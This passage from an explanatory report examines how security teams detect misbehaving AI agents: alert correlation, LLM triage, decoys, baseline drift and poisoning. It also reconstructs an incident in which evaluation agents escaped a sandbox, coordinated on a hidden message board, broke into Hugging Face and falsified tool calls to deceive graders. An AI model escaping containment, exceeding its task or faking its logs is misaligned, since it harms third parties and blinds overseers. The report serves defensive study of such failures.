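new *r* = 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*)

The risk halves every six hours. In the simplest case, an alarm sounds when the risk reaches 0.7 and at least two signals agree. Suppose three different rules fire close together, and each has a score of 0.8 and fires ten times a day. Each signal then has a weight of 0.4, and the risk rises to 0.4, then 0.64, then 0.78, which raises an alarm. If the same rules fired 990 times a day, each signal would have a weight of 0.008 and the risk would reach only about 0.02.

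With a limit of ten false alarms a day, correlation found 11 to 19 percentage points more of the attacks than tuned rules did. Letting part of the risk spread to linked accounts and machines raised recall on attacks that crossed several systems from 62% to 81%. These results are best cases, because the simulation recorded every system and nearly always identified who was acting. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Canale's systems detected activity from a team staging attacks only once within the same limit. In the simulation, recall also halved when the company became ten times larger and the limit stayed the same.

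This remedy may work less well for agents, because their signals can depend on one another as much as Salesforce's three baselines do. Codex's attempts to install Python were harmless but set off two rules, and the formula would count both alerts. If such alerts become common, the formula will give them less weight, but it will also give less weight to the same actions by a hijacked agent.

Correlating alerts can still make an investigation much easier. Elastic describes a developer's Mac that had been producing alerts since 20 July 2026, mostly about tunnelling software and noisy agent activity. Analysts started from two separate leads, a group of related alerts and a process under the agent that had contacted a website with a poor reputation. Together, the leads revealed a single sequence in which credentials left the machine and a program was set to start automatically.

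**Triage by a language model** has the largest measured effect on false alarms. The models in Canale's tests removed 90% of the false alarms they were given, but they also closed 31% to 44% of the attack cases. On the invented platform with 18 attacks and 1,800 false alarms, those rates would leave about 180 false alarms and 10 to 12 attacks. Precision would rise from 1% to about 6%, but analysts would no longer see six to eight of the attacks.

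Attackers control some of the text fields that the models read, and the models closed more alerts about real attacks when Canale put cover stories in those fields. Reinforcement learning didn't fix this kind of error. A small model closed 36% of the alerts about unfamiliar attacks before this training, and 43% to 86% after it across six training runs.

The more successful design let the model dismiss only alerts with a risk below 0.9, while a fixed policy sent the rest directly to analysts. Over three simulations with Google's Gemini 4 as the model, the whole system found 61% of the attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it. In three new simulations, the system found 57% of the attacks and the model dismissed four. The system found only 17% of attacks of types left out of the tuning.

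**Decoys**, such as fake credentials or fake tools, avoid the base-rate problem in a different way, because harmless work should almost never touch them. *AgentShield*, which uses fake tools, tested for false alarms by running 97 harmless tasks five times each, 485 runs in all. This check is useful but small for a large platform. Even if 485 independent runs produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.8%, or about 14,000 false alarms in 1.8 million sessions.

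Coding agents could also make decoys less reliable. The agent that copied a Mac's whole password store to find one token would have picked up any fake password in it. Sounding the alarm only when someone tries to log in with the fake password would avoid that false alarm, though an agent that tries every credential it has found could still set it off. Decoys also miss attackers who don't touch them. In the GitHub theft, the attacker asked for information about the author's repositories, so a fake password in a separate store would not have caught the theft. A fake private repository might have, because the agent had instructions to read all the repositories, but any honest request to summarise the user's projects would also set off that alarm.

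## What happens when normal behaviour changes?

A detector tuned to raise thirty alarms a day will do so only while the agents it monitors keep working as they did during tuning. Concept drift is a change over time in the data a detector monitors, which makes the patterns it learned from older data less accurate. In *From Noise to Signal*, Henshaw and Karmakar (2026) attribute drift in security monitoring to changes in users, systems, applications and attackers' behaviour. Agents add further causes, many of which take effect immediately.

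### Why agents change faster than people

An agent's normal behaviour can change much faster than an employee's working habits, which may last for years. The agent's behaviour depends on its model, instructions, tools and harness (the program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls), and developers can replace any of these in an afternoon.

A new model may do the same job in a different way. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tested 20 models on tasks whose environments changed partway through. GPT-5.4 looked up records of earlier work 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times, although both made 13 to 14 calls per task to the current environment. A monitoring system whose baseline included these lookups would probably flag an upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 as a serious anomaly. A model can also change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for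 Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

The harness can matter even more. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) compared how often coding agents took actions such as searching, editing and testing, on a scale from 0 (identical mixes of actions) to 1 (nothing in common). The same model's mix differed by 0.17 to 0.35 between harnesses, while two training variants of that model in the same harness differed by at most 0.003, though two unrelated models would probably differ more. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites an experiment in which Ben Sghaier and colleagues ran one model in 35 successive releases of a harness. The amount of text processed per task grew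 by over 70%, but the number of tasks solved did not rise significantly.

Developers also keep editing the instructions. *Agent READMEs* (2025) found that 67% of instruction files for Claude Code had changed in more than one saved revision.

Some tools change far more often than others. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked the official registry of Model Context Protocol servers for 89 days. About 12% of entries changed within 30 days, but three quarters of those observed long enough never changed, and the 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of the changes. An agent with well-chosen tools might therefore go months without a change in them. However, Bharti recorded only the registry's text, and a tool can change while its entry stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days and found that seven tools' responses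 had drifted, though every server's recorded version number stayed the same.

An agent's normal behaviour can change because users give it different work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, such as deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Security teams will probably see the agent access servers and credentials more often as a result.

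The containers that agents run in can also disappear before a detector has learned their normal behaviour. Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, explains that these containers often last from minutes to a few hours, while learning a baseline takes hours or days. Hirschberg's company, ARMO, sells a product that instead attaches the baseline to the deployment, the lasting definition from which new containers start, so a replacement container inherits the history of earlier ones.

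### From false alarms to missed attacks

Suppose an agent makes 20 ± 4 tool calls a session, so a session of 40 calls has a score of (40 − 20) / 4 = 5. A model upgrade then raises the mean to 30 and leaves the standard deviation at 4. The baseline covers a moving window of recent sessions, which gradually fills with sessions from the new model. If *p* is the new model's share of the window, then

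mean = 20 + 10*p*

standard deviation = √(16 + 100*p*(1 − *p*))

The second term under the root comes from the difference between the old and new means. The table assumes that session lengths follow a bell curve and that the alarm sounds at a score of 3.

| New sessions in the window | Mean | Standard deviation | Score for 40 calls | Calls at which the alarm sounds | Harmless new sessions that set it off |
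|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 4.0 | 5.00 | 32.0 | 31% |
| 10% | 21 | 5.0 | 3.80 | 36.0 | 7% |
| 25% | 22.5 | 5.9 | 2.97 | 40.2 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 25 | 6.4 | 2.34 | 44.2 | 0.02% |
| 75% | 27.5 | 5.9 | 2.12 | 45.2 | 0.01% |
| 100% | 30 | 4.0 | 2.50 | 42.0 | 0.1% |

When normal behaviour changes, the first problem is a burst of false alarms. For an agent that runs 100 times a day, they rise from about one a week to 31 a day.

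The alarms soon die down, but the detector has become less sensitive because mixing old and new sessions inflates the standard deviation. Analysts may mistake the drop in alarms for recovery. Once the new model's sessions make up a third of the window, the alarm sounds later than it would with a baseline built from those sessions alone. With a two-week window, this continues for about nine days. Some of the lost sensitivity is permanent, because 40 calls is less unusual for the new model than for the old one.

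False alarms also surged when Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from trained detectors without changing the alarm thresholds. When every tool was unfamiliar, the false positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for the detector that counted tools, and from 4.5% to 74% for the one that also used their order. Hiding some names during training, which had preserved the sequence detector's accuracy, also kept its false positive rate between 5% and 7%. Resetting the thresholds afterwards worked less well. In a test on unfamiliar kinds of work, the researchers reset them using 200 unlabelled sessions to restore the original alarm rate. The counting detector still flagged 22% to 31% of harmless sessions, and the sequence detector caught only 12% to 27% of attacks when 2% of sessions were attacks.

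### When the baseline learns the attack

The figures in the table would be the same if the ten extra calls came from a hijack instead of an upgrade. As hijacked sessions filled the window, the detector would learn to treat them as normal. This problem, called baseline contamination, can also happen without any drift if the misuse is already under way during the warm-up period.

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) showed early on that attackers can deliberately contaminate a detector's training data. The researchers studied a detector that learned the main patterns of traffic on large networks and raised an alarm when traffic departed from them. Each of three ways of tampering with the training data substantially improved attackers' chances of evading the detector.

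An attacker may be able to evade a baseline without tampering with anything, because harmful behaviour that changes gradually or imitates ordinary work can stay within the baseline's limits. Henshaw and Karmakar tested detection methods on 20 borderline cases of suspicious login activity. A statistical detector caught 15% of them, a set of fixed rules caught 20%, and the best language model caught 80%. The cases came from one small test network and did not involve agents, but they show how much a statistical detector can miss when no single measurement is extreme.

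Frequent updating therefore has a price. A short window gets through the false alarms sooner, but it also absorbs an attack sooner.

### Slowing the baseline down

The simplest protection is a **fixed reference period**, such as a month of sessions that someone has checked. Later sessions don't alter it, so gradual change eventually becomes visible, but so does every legitimate change. In the example, 31% of harmless sessions would keep setting off the alarm until someone approved a new reference period. Checking a month of sessions also takes time, and any attack the checkers miss stays in the reference.

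**Robust statistics** limit the influence of unusual sessions. If nine sessions have 20 calls each and a tenth has 120, the mean is 30 but the median is still 20. In *Integrity Attack Case Study*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) replaced the core of the network detector with a robust method. The new version resisted the poisoning and raised fewer false alarms than the original when both had learned from poisoned data. For an agent, however, rare legitimate work also has little effect on a median. If the 120-call session were a monthly report, it might raise an alarm every month. A median also offers no protection once harmful sessions make up more than half of the window.

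A defender can also restrict how far new data can move the baseline. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* studies a detector that keeps updating its estimate of normal behaviour. It proves that an unconstrained attacker can poison this estimate, but that suitable constraints can make poisoning arbitrarily difficult. The constraints it examines include limits on the share of traffic the attacker controls and on the false positive rate. The limit on attacker-controlled traffic may not hold for a busy public-facing agent, because strangers supply much of its input.

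### A separate baseline for each version

A company can keep old and new sessions separate by starting a new baseline whenever it changes the agent. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, tested whether detectors need this separation. The study used 1,198 recorded sessions, half with simulated attacks, from agents running on six models. Detectors trained on one model were right 92.7% of the time on that model and 49.2% of the time on the others, about the same as guessing. A detector trained on all six models and given the identity of the model it was monitoring was right 90.6% of the time.

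Most of that improvement came from having examples from every model, since a detector trained on all six without the label reached 89.8%. The measures that varied most between models included timing, which may partly reflect the providers' hardware. In *OpenClawBench* (2026), the problem was much smaller for a fine-tuned language model that looked for anomalies in agents' steps. Its F1 score was 0.767 on an agent model left out of training, compared with 0.793 when training included that model. Both studies compared different models, and neither followed one deployed agent through successive upgrades, which is the situation most companies face.

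Separate baselines also need data that doesn't exist yet for a new version. Sanna recommends 200 sessions per model, half of them attacks, and retraining every quarter or after any major update. Hirschberg notes that models, instructions and tools can change weekly or even daily. If an agent changes every week and its baseline takes two weeks to build, the baseline will never be finished. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, and restarting it only after a new baseline is ready and the agent has passed its checks. This closes the gap in monitoring, but the agent can't work in the meantime.

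A less drastic option is to check each behavioural change against the company's record of updates. Hirschberg asks whether an update happened at the right time, whether the agent's other behaviour stayed the same, and whether its computing use stayed within the usual range. The update also has to be of a kind that could explain the change. In one of Hirschberg's examples, an agent starts using a new set of permissions two hours after someone revised its prompt. A prompt revision wouldn't normally require new permissions, so an analyst should still investigate.

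Behaviour can also drift without an announced update. The provider may change a model without telling anyone, or users may slowly come to trust the agent with more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. From October 2025 to January 2026, the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The rise was smooth across model releases. A company that set an alarm at 25 minutes in October would have had more and more false alarms.

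### Replaying test tasks

A company can look for hidden changes by giving the agent the same test tasks after every update, and on a schedule in between. *RADE* (2026) suggests a simple measure of the difference between versions *t* and *t* + 1:

*D* = the probability that *g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)

Here *g*(*x*) is the type of outcome for request *x*, such as answering, refusing, asking a person or authorising an action. If the type of outcome changes for 25 of 500 test requests, *D* is 5%. These 25 requests need inspection, though some of the changes may be improvements.

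Models also vary when nothing has changed. In an experiment by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the same model version gave different answers to 2.8% of repeated questions in one case and 7.0% in another. So a *D* of 5% could be due to chance alone, and it makes sense to run the tests twice on the old version first. In a small manual test in *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a security check the next. In the paper, the suspected cause is a silent change at the provider, but one failure could also be random variation.

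The measure misses any change in behaviour that doesn't change the type of outcome. If an agent used to email the customer and now emails a stranger, both outcomes count as "authorised an action". A defender who also records the tool calls and their arguments during testing could catch this, and could use those records to start a baseline before the new version goes live. That first baseline would probably be too narrow, however, because test tasks are usually tidier than real requests.

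### Learned limits and declared limits

A company can declare in advance what an agent may do, rather than learn what it normally does. A delivery agent might have permission to use four tools, contact two addresses and read at most 100 records a session. These limits require no history, so they work from the first session, and drift and contamination can't change them. A breach is also easier to interpret than an anomaly, because either something is wrong or the declaration is out of date.

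The drawback of such limits is that someone has to understand the job well enough to write them, and has to revise them whenever the job changes. This is feasible for a delivery agent but much harder for a general assistant. A limit high enough for the busiest legitimate day also allows room for theft on a quiet day. If the agent in the earlier example had a cap of 60 calls, the model upgrade would cause almost no false alarms, but the suspicious session of 40 calls would also pass. Hirschberg similarly objects to relying on permissions alone, since an agent may use only a few of the permissions it holds.

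ARMO combines the two by observing an agent until its profile settles and then enforcing the profile as a policy. This saves writing limits by hand, but if the profile includes an attacker's behaviour, the policy will permit it. Someone should therefore review the profile before the company enforces it, particularly the outside addresses and credentials.

For most agents, it probably makes sense to declare limits on the few actions that could do serious harm, such as sending data outside the company, and to use learned baselines for the rest. Invariant Labs' rule of one repository per session is one such limit, and it would have stopped the GitHub theft whatever model the agent was running.

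## What did monitoring catch and miss in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion?

Setting a limit on an agent doesn't protect anyone if the people who learn that the agent has broken it let the agent continue. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet. Without human direction, its agents got out and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's production systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

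Monitoring systems at both companies recorded signs of this activity before anyone understood what they meant. The companies later published detailed accounts, so readers can trace what happened to each signal.

### Three alerts at OpenAI

The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a hacking task. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but they could all install software from a shared repository, and some began leaving notes there for one another. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 describes three alerts from its monitoring systems.

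| Alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June: a port sweep inside the research network | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the repository as a message board and as a route to other systems | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July: the repository had gone down under heavy agent traffic | An intruder had administrator control of the repository and had added a user account and plugins that could run commands | Took the repository offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
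| 19 July: unusual calls about identities and permissions, linked to the repository's roles | Agents in an ExploitGym run were breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure | Began stopping ExploitGym that day and had blocked new runs by 20 July |

A port sweep tries many network ports to find services that answer, and intruders often begin with one. The alert of 27 June correctly flagged a sweep two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI did not miss this warning, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as having missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The responders traced the sweep to the right evaluation and found the message board, but they let the run continue. The agents had taken administrator control of the repository on 26 June, and they kept using it until 4 July.

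A hacking evaluation naturally produces signs of hacking, which may be why the on-call staff weren't more worried. But while the evaluation could explain an agent scanning a network, it couldn't explain supposedly isolated agents exchanging notes. As Hirschberg advises for software updates, a known cause should be of a kind that explains the particular change.

On 5 July the responders acted much more firmly. The repair removed the shared credential and blocked the paths that the agents had exploited. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Their colleagues had learned about the board eight days earlier. The agents reached the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, and by that afternoon they had a new message board in the rebuilt repository.

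On 6 July, three requests to outside addresses failed in the rebuilt repository. Failed calls are the kind of warning sign the NCSC recommends watching for, but OpenAI's list of events doesn't include an alert about these. Three failures would be easy to miss on a busy research network, but perhaps harder to miss in a system that responders had rebuilt that morning after a break-in.

There were also earlier signs. Agents first wrote a stray file to the repository on 20 April, and around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The report doesn't say what that team did next. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* report notes that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the breach. A rule that flagged first-time writes to the repository could have raised an alarm in April, since the agents were only supposed to install packages from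 it. One stray file would probably have looked harmless, but the many notes that came later would have been harder to dismiss.

The report lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, which covers the whole intrusion at Hugging Face. The alert on 19 July concerned separate activity against OpenAI's own systems. It came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool.

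Since the intrusion, OpenAI has introduced monitors meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders can't show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are now expected to pause the work. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

This rule would probably have stopped the June run if an alert counts as "false" only when nothing improper happened. If responders may also dismiss an alert because a hacking test caused it, the rule would have changed little. The rule could also often interrupt research needlessly if most severe alerts turn out to be harmless, because it would halt work for each one that staff can't explain quickly.

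### Weak signals at Hugging Face

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without help from OpenAI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate events that may matter from the daily noise in its security telemetry. The company says it found the compromise by correlating those events.

Canale tested this kind of correlation in simulation. At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on a machine that processes datasets, collected cloud credentials and moved into other internal systems. An analyst who saw only one of these steps might attribute it to a faulty job or an engineer's experiment, but an innocent explanation for all of them together is much less likely. The disclosure doesn't say which events the model linked, how it scored them or how many false alarms it normally raises.

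Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, adds that the agents' reconnaissance appeared as probes, each below the threshold for escalation. Lee co-wrote an incident post-mortem that Hugging Face's responders reviewed. Adrien Carreira, who helped reconstruct the attack at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that the agent seemed to be mapping out what it could do and behaved somewhat cautiously.

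Hugging Face's later technical account describes weaker detection than its first disclosure did. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several layers of the company's defences produced signals, but the severity of the alerts did not rise as it should have, so the signals were not connected while the attack was running. The two accounts are consistent if the correlation worked but came late, which the dates support. The table gives noze's daily counts of the actions that Hugging Face later reconstructed.

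| Day in July 2026 | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a control channel |
| Friday 10 | 1,135 | Quiet reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 | 7,677 | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| Sunday 12 | 3,892 | Using stolen credentials on the internal network |
| Monday 13 | 1,130 | Copying data and cleaning up |

Two thirds of the actions took place at the weekend. The last one came on Monday at 14:14 UTC, after the security team had cut the agents' network access. On Thursday, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". It then changed its alerting so that a severe signal pages a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that part of the delay was in alerting a person rather than in detecting the signal.

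An alarm based on volume would have been little help just before the intrusion, because Friday, the last full day before the agents got in, was nearly the quietest of the five days. Much of the earlier activity also took place on other companies' machines, where Hugging Face had no telemetry.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions, which the company grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Long extracts in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* show that an essential record came from outside the company. The agents had taken over a code-testing service on another provider's machines and used it as their base. Hugging Face's team retrieved some of the agents' logs from that base while shutting the attack down.

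The team worked out which shell commands the agents' logs contained and matched them with Hugging Face's own records from the affected machines and services. Dai and colleagues' tests showed why having two separate records is valuable, but here the agents' logs were available partly by luck. If the agents had deleted them, or the responders had not reached them, the team might not have been able to recover many of the commands.

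Reading 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face gave the log to analysis agents built on a language model. The agents put the events in order, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and tried to separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

The team needed the list of stolen credentials urgently, because a stolen credential keeps working until someone revokes it. The agents had compressed and encrypted much of their traffic. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, and that the team found four times as many after reproducing the agents' key. A company that stopped at the plain search could have unknowingly left most of the stolen credentials active.

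Most of the 17,600 actions failed. This gave the defenders more traces to find, but also hid the successful steps among thousands of failed ones. Lee reports that the evidence included the agents' monologues and scattered benchmark code that the responders could not tell apart from real rootkits (programs that hide an intruder's presence). The team therefore rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies, which was probably wiser than trusting people or models to determine which machines were safe.

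The reconstruction also leaves out whatever the team could not recover. In September 2026, outside researchers found traces of the attack on a public link-shortening site, where the agents had stored code in chains of links. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how they decoded more than 80,000 payloads. When they told Hugging Face on 21 September, the company knew the agents had used link shorteners but did not know about this list. It said the payloads duplicated ones it already had, and it had revoked the credentials in July. So the discovery may not add much to the known damage, but the links had been public for over two months.

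### Why hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the log with leading models run by other companies. This required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. This also kept the attack data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it. It adds that the experience isn't an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

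The refusals are hard to avoid if a provider knows nothing about the person asking, because an attacker could submit the same log and claim to be investigating it. A provider could approve certain security teams in advance, but Lee warns against relying on such exceptions in place of a model the team has already tested. Hugging Face already had the hardware and skills to run a large model in-house, but a smaller company might need an outside investigator to provide them. Hugging Face's disclosure gives no error rate for GLM-5.2's analysis, so the speed of the analysis is better established than its accuracy.

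### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on Thursday 16 July. It did not know who was responsible or which model had powered the agents. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data were affected. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack.

The alert of 19 July did not point to Hugging Face either. While following it up, however, OpenAI's responders found an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files. On 20 July they discovered Hugging Face credentials among those files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Three indicators then matched:

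- **Credentials:** Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after finding that its intruder had taken them.
- **A hostname:** the name of OpenAI's software repository had turned up in Hugging Face's investigation.
- **An account name:** Hugging Face had also come across the same account on the storage service.

The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because two unrelated intruders can obtain the same leaked password. An internal OpenAI hostname in the attack records is much stronger evidence, and the shared storage account linked the same set of files to both cases. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned that it was responsible through this request to revoke credentials. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July.

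### What could an earlier exchange have changed?

If Hugging Face had already found the hostname by 16 July, sending it to OpenAI could have connected the cases up to four days sooner. The intrusion at Hugging Face was over by then, but OpenAI could have stopped the evaluation before its agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. The published accounts don't say when Hugging Face first noticed the hostname or understood whose it was.

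The disclosure of 16 July contained no such indicators. It did describe the attackers' autonomous system, which ran thousands of actions through short-lived test environments and was apparently built on a tool for security research. Eleven days earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a compromise by agents in a hacking evaluation. Someone who knew about both incidents might have searched OpenAI's logs for connections to Hugging Face, even without a hostname or account name to start from.

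To protect Hugging Face, a warning would have had to come from OpenAI, and much sooner. At 09:41 UTC on 10 July, an agent posted 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the message board. Within 19 hours, by 04:38 the next morning, the same agent had obtained internal data from a Hugging Face machine. If anyone at OpenAI had been reading the board, they could have asked Hugging Face that day to revoke the credentials. The attack began with an upload to Hugging Face, which required a credential with write permission, and OpenAI has said it saw no sign that the agents managed to create their own accounts.

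Revoking the credentials might only have delayed the agents, which had found all 14 in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site and could have used other leaked credentials instead. But even a day's delay would have given both companies more time, and a warning that agents were collecting write credentials might have prompted Hugging Face to examine its weak signals more closely.

So the exchange was slow mainly because OpenAI did not understand its alerts. A formal sharing scheme could have passed on only what one of the companies had recognised as an attack. Security vendors such as Elastic have since matched the stages of the intrusion to detection rules, which may help other organisations detect similar attacks.

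### What the agents' own records show

OpenAI already had much of the missing evidence. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning they wrote before acting. Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models independently, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days.

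They found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Over 50 agents were on the board within hours of its first message. Many of them wrote openly about what they were doing. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one agent wrote in its reasoning. Others acknowledged that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway.

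A monitor that read this text would have had much clearer evidence than one that only counted network connections. OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it used them mainly on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research runs like this one.

METR's figures have limits. The investigators used AI agents for much of the reading, though they describe these agents as often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and their remit did not include judging OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the alerts.

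### OpenAI's tests in hindsight

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses in its products would have caught the attack. One of them, auto-review, uses a second model to check any tool call that needs elevated permissions before the call runs. The second model can block the call or send it to the user for confirmation. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments on recorded sessions from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested.

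The result is encouraging because it suggests that individual actions looked dangerous even without a view of the whole attack. But OpenAI chose sessions it already knew were part of the incident, so the test measures recall on one known attack. The report doesn't give the number of sessions tested or the rate at which the reviewer flags harmless ones. False alarms could be frequent in a hacking evaluation, where even an agent that follows the rules is trying to break into systems.

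Early warning is the hard part because false alarms can outnumber real ones while few agents are involved. METR says the experiments launched tens of thousands of agents. As a hypothetical example, suppose 30,000 were running, and a reviewer caught every agent on the message board but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. When 50 agents had joined the board, there would have been about 350 alarms, and only one in seven would have been real. Once 1,200 had joined, four in five alarms would have been real, but by then the agents were inside Hugging Face. Responders could do better by noticing that flagged agents were using the same board.

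OpenAI also claims that the reasoning monitors it runs now would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents reasoned openly. However, the company expanded and revised the monitors after the incident, and it says hindsight made its retrospective reviews better at finding this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use monitors unchanged since before the attack, or a different attack that their designers had never seen. It would also have to include how people respond to alerts, since those who received the 27 June alert understood much of it and still let the run continue.

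Replaying old sessions also can't show how agents would behave if they knew a reviewer was checking them. These agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records for signs of cheating, and they put considerable effort into deceiving it. METR found that at least 96 records, about 7% of those it examined, contained falsified tool calls, in which the agents displayed one command while running another. All the cases METR noticed were small tests, but it could not rule out that it had missed larger ones.

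METR found altered outputs in the records that OpenAI gave it. This appears to contradict OpenAI's report, which says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two reports may describe different logs or different attempts, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing.

Auto-review will approve a command if the reviewer sees a harmless one, even if the machine runs a different one. The agents could not hide the steps that set up this deception, so the reviewer would have had to catch it during those steps. A separate record of what the machine ran could also expose the switch. But some agents had taken full control of the virtual machine around their test environment, so the recorder would have had to run outside that virtual machine too.

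## How does an attack seen in one place become a detection used elsewhere?

By the end of July 2026, Hugging Face could describe in detail how OpenAI's agents had broken in. Before another company can use that description to look for the same kind of attack in its own logs, someone has to turn it into detection content, such as a rule, a query or a retrained filter. They then have to test whether it works on that company's systems.

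### From one incident to a rule

Suppose an analyst confirms that a poisoned issue led a coding agent to read cloud credentials from a developer's disk and send them out in a web request. Turning that finding into a rule usually takes eight steps:

1. Record the observation. The analyst saves the log entries before they expire and notes the agent, the file, the address and the time between the read and the request.
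2. Form a hypothesis that the records could disprove, such as "other agents here have read stored credentials and then contacted an address new to the company".
3. Hunt for it in past records. The search may find more victims. It will also find harmless sessions that fit the hypothesis, which give a first idea of how many false alarms to expect.
4. Choose how general to make the rule.
5. Test it on staged attacks and on ordinary work.
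6. Deploy it, at first only recording matches, so that a bad rule doesn't flood the analysts or block anyone's work.
7. Measure how many alarms it raises and how many are real.
8. Retire it when a repair has closed the weakness or another rule covers the same attack.

Testing a rule on ordinary work takes a lot of data. If the rule raises no alarms in *n* harmless sessions, its true false positive rate could still be up to about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 10,000 sessions that is 0.03%, or 30 false alarms a day at a company that runs 100,000 sessions a day. Tests on attacks are usually much smaller. A rule that catches all ten staged versions of an attack could have a true recall as low as 74%, at the same confidence, even if the ten are a fair sample of what attackers will do.

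Deciding when to retire a rule can also be difficult. If it hasn't fired for months, attackers may have stopped using the attack it detects, or a software update may have renamed a field that the rule depends on. Staging the attack again is the easiest way to find out.

### Indicators or methods

A rule can search for indicators, such as the thief's web address, or more generally for tradecraft, meaning the thief's method. A rule that searches for the address will almost never flag harmless work, but the thief can defeat it by registering another one. A rule that searches for the method is harder to escape, because the thief still has to read a credential and get it out. It also raises more false alarms, because legitimate agents do both of these things too. The security analyst David Bianco's "Pyramid of Pain" (2013) ranks evidence by how hard it is for attackers to change, with file hashes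 and addresses near the bottom and methods at the top.

Agents can make indicators go out of date even faster. In the July intrusion, control traffic kept moving between public services, and Elastic warns that such traffic rarely leaves a lasting address to block.

Attackers' methods change less. CISA's bulletin *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (1 December 2026) reports numerous US incidents in which intruders used AI-driven attack tools. According to CISA, these tools increase the speed and scale of intrusions but don't change the intruders' methods or the weaknesses they target. If so, detection rules based on methods should keep working, though analysts will have less time to respond to each alarm.

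Indicators are still very useful for searching past logs, because an attacker who switches to a new address can't change the old one already recorded there. Indicators, including a hostname and two stolen credentials, also connected OpenAI's investigation with Hugging Face's.

### A rule for stolen credentials

For the theft from the developer's disk, a rule about the method could look like this:

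```
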